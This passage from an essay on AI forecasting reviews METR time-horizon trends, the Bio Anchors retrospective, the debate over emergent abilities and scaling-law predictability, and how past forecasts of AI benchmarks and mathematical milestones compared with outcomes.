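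A forecaster therefore needs a reason to think the faster trend will last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute. METR's November 2026 estimate is a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still 10× growth a year, so it shows no slowdown yet. Growth could even speed up if AI systems do more of the research, and METR has attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance.

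Cotra had to make this choice in January 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 came out weeks later with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and in March Cotra predicted more than 100 hours by December.

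METR reported 27 hours in November, which is much closer to the first forecast than to the revised one. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the comparison doesn't establish which forecast was right. But it shows the risk of revising a forecast based on one model, particularly when that model's interval spanned more than a factor of ten.

### The 2020 Bio Anchors forecast

The best-known forecast based on inputs is Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" from 2020, which estimated when developers would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Scott Alexander's explainer *Biological Anchors* describes, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs and how much compute it would take to train a neural network of that size. That requirement would fall as algorithms improved, while growth in spending and cheaper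 chips would make larger training runs affordable. The forecast date was when developers would first be able to afford the required compute.

Nobody knew how much training a brain-sized network would need, so Cotra used several estimates, called anchors. Some assumed the system would have to learn tasks lasting seconds, and others tasks lasting up to years. The highest anchor, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, was an estimate of all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. A weighted average of the anchors gave a median date in the early 2050s.

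Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten compares these assumptions with later Epoch AI figures compiled by the analyst John Crox. According to the retrospective, effective compute was forecast to grow 3.6× a year but actually grew 10.7× a year. Dividing each figure by algorithmic progress gives the implied growth in training compute.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
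| Spending and chip prices | Rising spending, falling prices | Both close to the forecast |
| Length of training runs | No growth | Growing |
| Training compute per year | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute per year | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Compute required for transformative AI | Weighted average of the anchors | Still unknown |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in effective compute. Longer training runs could account for the rest, since Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown 1.4× a year. The real error may be larger than the one in the table, because Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth in training compute is 5× a year, not 3.6×. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, effective compute would then grow 15× a year.

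Small differences in yearly growth change the date considerably. Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and the requirement as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew at a constant 3.6× a year from 2020, it would close that gap in about 22 years, or by 2042. At 10.7× a year, it would take about 12 years, or until 2032. This simple calculation gives earlier dates than Cotra's because it uses one requirement and constant growth.

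Cotra warned that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of any part of the forecast. The main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which gave a halving time of about 16 months. A separate review of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's, reasoning that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow, well-defined test but can't directly optimize for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet.

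That adjustment explains less than a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. Without it, Cotra would have used growth of about 1.7× a year, still far below 3×. Alexander attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so little room for improvement remained, while progress on harder tasks was much faster.

Alexander concludes that the method worked well and that one bad input spoiled the result. As evidence, he cites Crox's recalculation of a later version of the model, which the researcher Tom Davidson had extended to include AI systems speeding up AI research. Using Epoch AI's figures moved the model's median date from 2043 to 2030. But Alexander judges the 2030 date by how well it matches current expectations, which could also be wrong. The recalculation shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs, but it does not show that the model's estimate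 of the required compute was right.

The anchors are harder to defend. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized system that learns tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast. Critics of the retrospective reply that the cancellation may be luck, and that if a procedure produces some estimates that clearly have no bearing on the question, there is little reason to trust the rest. Another criticism is that a forecaster with so many adjustable assumptions might have reached a respectable-sounding date even with the right figure for algorithmic progress. This is hard to test, though Cotra had little choice of evidence for that figure.

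One of the three later criticisms Alexander reviews came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, who expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such change has happened and that reasoning models were too small a shift to count. Critics of the retrospective disagree, because reasoning models let developers improve performance without the growth in training compute that Bio Anchors tracked. Yudkowsky's broader argument has held up better. He argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra expected or because researchers would find better ones.

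The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep improving. Alexander rejects this but credits Nostalgebraist with noticing how much the forecast depended on a few rough guesses, including the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important inputs. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

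Alexander suggests that ranges might have shown how much the Bio Anchors forecast depended on algorithmic progress. They would have helped only if they were wide enough. The evidence Cotra cited gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, which correspond to algorithmic progress of about 1.3× to 1.9× a year, so a range drawn from it would still have left out 3× a year. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the main assumptions of such models and compare their predictions with outcomes.

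## Judging whether an ability could have been predicted from scaling

A forecast based on compute and algorithmic efficiency estimates a model's general capability but does not predict which particular abilities it will have. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether some abilities appear without warning as models grow, and how much of the apparent suddenness comes from how they score the tests.

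### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

A specific ability can appear abruptly while average loss falls smoothly, because even a large change on one task barely affects the average. Ganguli and colleagues give three examples:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU (DeepMind's Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
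| Writing short programs (Google) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The evidence for a sudden change varies. The two Gopher results come from models that differ almost 50-fold in size, so the score may have risen gradually in between. The Google models' score barely changed as their size grew by two orders of magnitude, then doubled when their size next doubled.

Some abilities also stay unknown until someone tests for them, because users can give a language model any text. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players then found ways to make it discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models as simple recommendation systems, a use that researchers had rarely studied, and found that larger models performed better. Nobody had measured that trend before, so forecasters could not have extended it to larger models.

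### The 2022 claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that researchers couldn't predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results. Typically, models score near chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it.

One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then scored above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without that change.

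Some techniques also helped only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before answering, beat ordinary prompting only above roughly 10²³ FLOP of training compute.

Wei and colleagues noted two complications themselves. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose accuracy was still near chance. The scale at which an ability appeared could also differ between models. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model scored near chance, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better, although it was smaller and took less compute to train. They suggested that better data or differences in design might explain this.

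The improvement in loss makes an ability's absence in smaller models weaker evidence that the ability was unpredictable. A model that scores near zero can't yet do the whole task, but it may still be getting closer.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this point into a general explanation. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent. If the model earns credit only when every step is right, then

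score = pⁿ

The table applies this to a task with ten steps.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Score if all ten must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 70% adds less than three points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 60%. The number of wrong steps falls steadily throughout.

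A short test makes the jump look even sharper. If each question takes ten steps and every step must be right, a model with 60% accuracy per step would answer about 60 questions out of 10,000 correctly. On a 100-question test, that model has a 55% chance of getting every question wrong and scoring zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by giving GPT-3 models of four sizes two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. Even the smallest model did better than chance when they kept the original scoring but added more test questions.

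The same conversion can be applied roughly to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. If every answer has three digits and errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. The last increase is still large, but the earlier progress is much easier to see.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these methods. In a more direct test, the jumps that Google's LaMDA models showed on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's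 probabilities are from the right answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported cases of emergent abilities came from the choice of measure, but they did not claim that such abilities are impossible. They couldn't test models such as PaLM and Gopher, which were private.

### What survived the reply

Users may need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. For these users, a rise from 11% to 60% in fully correct answers is a real change in what the model can do, even if accuracy per step improved smoothly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that jumps on one measure and rises steadily on another should still count as emergent. A forecaster can predict both measures without settling that question.

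The all-or-nothing score is harder to predict than per-step accuracy, because small errors in the per-step forecast compound over many steps. If a forecaster expects 93% accuracy per step and the model reaches 95%, the forecast score for a ten-step task is 48% and the actual score is 60%. For a 50-step task, the forecast is 2.7% and the actual score is 7.7%, almost three times as high.

Later studies also found jumps that remained under finer measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

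One reason may be that a model must learn to answer multiple-choice questions before its knowledge can affect its score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They reset the model's last layers to random values and trained it again on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, changing only the random starting values.

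When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around chance or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter version did so consistently at only 10%. The split also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause it.

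If a company trains one model of each size, a lucky training run after an unlucky one looks like a sudden jump, even when the chance of success rises gradually. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the same pattern in the openly released Pythia models. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten models with 160 million parameters did. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting both the probability that a model learns a skill and how well it performs if it does.

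Some tasks require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can't solve without a certain number of layers, however performance is measured. This proves that real thresholds exist, but the problem is artificial, so it doesn't show that they are common in ordinary use.

The 2022 claim was therefore too broad, and so is the idea that a better measure removes every jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

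### How often tasks scale predictably

Sudden jumps are only one way for a prediction to fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They counted a task as predictable if its results lay close to

score = a·e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, performance got worse as loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat before it rises.

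A task's category often depends on the experiment, so the 39% isn't a general rate for AI abilities. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance changed direction in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. The two studies used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

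The text used to measure loss mattered too. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4. That was the order when the researchers measured loss on C4, but it reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

Even the direction of a trend can change with scale. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries. One winning task asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake, but larger models more often corrected the mistake. On several of the winning tasks, performance began to improve again in the largest PaLM models, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted further decline.

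### Predicting scores from smaller models

Newer studies have found ways to make predictions more reliable, at least under controlled conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted test scores directly from training compute. Their formula is

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much. Across 12 tests, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

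This looks much better than 39%, but Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and chose popular tests. They also left out of the fit any model that scored less than five points above chance, so their result is little help in predicting when an ability will first appear. If frontier compute grows 5× a year, a 6.7-fold increase also takes only about 14 months.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Results on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

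When small models score near zero on a test, researchers can instead measure the probability the models assign to the correct answer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) did this for GSM8K and for tests of programming and trivia, and found that models of all sizes fell on a single curve relating that probability to general loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also found smoother trends with a measure of this kind than with accuracy. But a smooth rise in this probability doesn't by itself show when a model will start to answer correctly.

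van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, addressed this problem by making hard questions easier. They showed each model part of a worked solution and varied how much it could see. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, the formula they fitted is

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃)))

where H is the size of the hint and the β values are constants. A larger hint has the same effect in this formula as more compute. Small models with hints can therefore reveal the curve that larger models follow without them. To predict a large model's ordinary score, the researchers set H to zero.

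For their longest forecast, the researchers gave hints in another way, by blending each small model's predictions with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a 10²³ FLOP model to within three points of the true 25.9%. A standard forecast was 13 points too low with the same models, and still 12 points too low with models of up to 10²² FLOP added.

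At 5× growth a year, a thousandfold increase in compute takes over four years, so this test is much more demanding than the 6.7-fold one. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs a worked solution for every question, and the long forecast also depended on training several models of most sizes. With only one model of each size, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

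A different approach uses the early part of a training run to predict the rest. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later test scores from its early scores and the probabilities it gives to individual tokens. From the first 20% of a run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points. A standard S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss. Average loss therefore leaves out useful information, since two models can have the same average but be good at predicting different tokens. The method helps a developer during training, but it can't forecast a model whose training hasn't started.

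In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that loss scaled regularly even in models with only 4 million parameters, but they had to try many training settings to see this. They couldn't fit a reliable law with 16 settings for each model size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Their predictions also became much less reliable for models far larger than those they had tested.

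Their approach assumes that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss. This is only approximately true. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that limits the size of the weights. Some had similar loss but performed differently on later tasks, and some with lower loss did worse.

### A checklist for a claimed surprise

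Four questions help to judge whether scaling trends could have predicted an ability:

1. Did anyone test smaller models built in the same way?
2. Did a finer measure show progress before the main score rose?
3. Did anyone record a prediction beforehand?
4. Did new data, post-training, prompts or tools change the system?

If nobody tested smaller models, the ability may have improved steadily without anyone noticing. Testing only a few widely spaced model sizes isn't enough to show a sudden change, and neither is a single run of each size if results vary by chance. Small models also need careful tuning, or their failures may reflect poor settings.

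A finer measure should match how the task works, such as the share of correct steps in a long calculation. If it improved steadily, researchers could have predicted the ability, though not necessarily when it would become useful. If it was also flat, the case for a real threshold is stronger. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also checking whether the jump persists with different prompts and on different subsets of the questions.

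The third question distinguishes cases where a forecast was wrong from cases where nobody made one. A curve that fits after the event shows that a prediction was possible, but someone choosing among many formulas can usually find one that fits. It is a better test to fit the curve without the largest model's result and then predict that result, as van Adrichem and colleagues did. A forecast published before training is better still, because nobody can adjust the method to a result that doesn't exist yet.

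Changes in how a model is trained or used can produce a jump in ability that has little to do with scale. Wei and colleagues report that training on written instructions at first improved performance on new tasks only in models with around 68 billion parameters, and reduced it in models with 8 billion or fewer. Other researchers soon got similar behavior from a model with 11 billion. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters that people rated above much larger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a sharp improvement in adding large numbers when users prompted models to work step by step. Giving models a calculator would have a similar effect. A forecast based on compute alone can't account for such changes, so its failure to predict the jump doesn't show that the compute trend was wrong.

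The table applies the questions to three of the older cases.

| Case | Smaller models tested | Progress on a finer measure | Recorded expectation | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 adds three-digit numbers | Yes | Yes, on four-digit addition | None in these studies | None |
| PaLM beats chance on Word in Context | Yes | Not reported | GPT-3's developers suspected that the design was the obstacle | No major change in design |
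| Models benefit from training on instructions | Yes | Not reported | None in these studies | Later training methods worked in much smaller models |

The way answers were scored explains much of the apparent jump in models' ability to add numbers. Word in Context is better evidence of a surprise, because the developers had recorded an explanation other than scale for the earlier failures, and more scale turned out to be enough. The 68-billion-parameter threshold for following instructions came from one training method and no longer held once researchers found better methods.

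Outsiders can seldom answer all four questions for current frontier models, because doing so requires a series of smaller models trained with the same recipe. Only one of the five model families that van Adrichem and colleagues studied was designed as such a series. Developers run small experiments before large training runs, so they are in a much better position to make these predictions and could publish them before the large run begins.

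## Scoring past forecasts against what happened

Developers rarely publish a prediction before a large training run, but outside forecasters have recorded many in contests, tournaments and surveys since 2016. Enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the predictions with the results. Most forecasts of AI capability were too low, though the size of the error depends heavily on who made them, and in some well-known cases forecasters expected progress sooner than it came.

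### What makes a score fair

A fair comparison needs a forecast and a rule for deciding the outcome, both recorded beforehand. These rules are hardest to write for broad ideas such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. One way to get an answer is to rely on opinion. A 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a later survey, which asked whether more than half of an expert panel would agree that it exists.

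The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that an event has a 20% chance expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20%, 0.20 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. Forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

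Many forecasters also give an 80% interval, which should contain the true value about 80% of the time. If much more than 20% of outcomes fall outside, the intervals were too narrow. If nearly all of those outcomes are above the interval, the medians were probably too low as well. When the median forecast was 40% and the result is 70%, the error is modest if the interval was 15% to 75%, but serious if it ended at 50%.

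A useful forecast should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming no change or extending the recent trend. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon narrowly passes this test. METR later measured 27 hours, and the forecast was closer to that figure than the long-run trend was.

### The contest on the MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had released. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

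| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing deliberately altered images) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score at the start of the contest was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to almost double, but it rose sevenfold, to 50.3%. The results on MATH and MMLU were both far into the upper tails of the forecasts. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic.

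Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought it 90% likely that the actual score of 50.3% would have been above the 95th percentile even of an unrestricted forecast. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no limit on the range. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be above 50.3%.

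A commenter on Steinhardt's review argued that a wider range would have been reasonable in 2021, because researchers had tried few models on MATH and scores on new benchmarks sometimes jump. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter thought the forecast should have given even a MATH score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted to reasoning with hindsight.

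Forecasts for the second year were better. Steinhardt registered some in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the methods of two published models would already give about 74.2%.

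This result also depended on the question's rules, which didn't allow calculators. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH. The forecasts were far below that score, but Steinhardt found them slightly too high under the rules.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and about shorter-term trends, including AI progress. They could revise their forecasts until October 31, 2022 (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*), about a month before ChatGPT appeared. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, scores the 38 of 172 questions that have since come due. For four AI questions, it gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

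| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad result gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both close to the maximum penalty of 1. But the four outcomes aren't independent, since all of them depended on better language models and two concern competition mathematics. The four errors are therefore weaker evidence than four unrelated ones would be.

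The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, so their mistake about AI was not part of a general habit of expecting slow progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured only 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

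Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

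In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither group substantially changed the other's views in four months, even though the tournament rewarded good arguments. Accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to views on long-term risk, so the results so far don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

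In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, to predict the best benchmark scores and other measures for the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was far more optimistic about AI than most people. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results and counted how many of the participants' 80% intervals contained the true value.

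| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human expert level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
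| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On average, 77% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. This doesn't prove that the forecasters judged their uncertainty well. Everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome, so there were only seven tests. Only about a third of the participants gave usable intervals. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the share of intervals that contained it may be out of date.

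The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate because errors in opposite directions offset each other. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey. Epoch AI found that the median was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterward.

On Cybench, some participants said the test was hard but didn't consider how fast scores had been rising. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected scores to reach the benchmark's practical ceiling of about 90%, because companies were working hard on coding and because reasoning models suited the tasks.

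Revenue was the largest miss. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4×, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Actual growth was 4.8×. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for almost half of the error and faster-than-expected growth for the rest.

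People who expected very capable machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence of which group is right about the longer term. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters for replacing workers.

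### Forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, periodically asks the same experts and superforecasters new questions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that this could help separate real changes of mind from noise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the variation in forecasts, so a median doesn't show how widely opinions range.

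Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with the results in October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
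| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made these comparisons before the year had ended, when a forecast could already be proved too low but not yet too high. This biases them toward the conclusion that forecasters were too cautious. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion, for example, looked too high in October but could still have proved correct. The timing can't explain the size of the gap on FrontierMath, where the score was already almost three times the forecast.

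Cotra also graded some 2026 predictions early, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*. In January Cotra had predicted that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A wave of AI-proved theorems seemed to refute this, but Cotra reread the prediction and found the case more ambiguous.

### Open problems in mathematics

Few recorded forecasts missed by as many years as those about mathematical research. A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 researchers, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences, when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Each of these seven problems carried a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution, with a computer-checked proof, to the Millennium problem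 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The median was therefore about 28 years too late, but a median doesn't show how unlikely the researchers thought an early solution was. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the earlier surveys in this series asked each person for several pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps take judgment. If the 2024 survey used the same method, different choices of curve could move the result somewhat earlier or later than 2054, but they are unlikely to explain an error of this size.

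LEAP asked a similar question between August 18 and September 15, 2025, about whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem (LEAP, 2025). The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. The question counted help as well as a full solution, so the experts were less optimistic than the figure suggests. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14, so this error alone wouldn't show that Todd's method was bad.

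Todd gives two reasons for the low estimate. FrontierMath scores rose much faster than Todd had expected, and Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy". A single correct prediction is weak evidence of skill, since many public figures make bold claims about AI.

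Earlier surveys had also placed research mathematics far in the future. In the 2016 survey that Alexander reviewed, the median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066. By 2022 it was 2037. The median date for matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest, moved from 2051 to 2027. Few other milestones moved so much closer between the two surveys, so many researchers had noticed that AI was improving at mathematics, but they still expected much slower progress than actually occurred.

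### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters instead expected progress to be faster than it was. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write, described very rapid progress from 2025 onward. Their later estimates put actual progress at 65% and 75% of the predicted pace, at which developments expected to take 12 months would have taken about 18 or 16. The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

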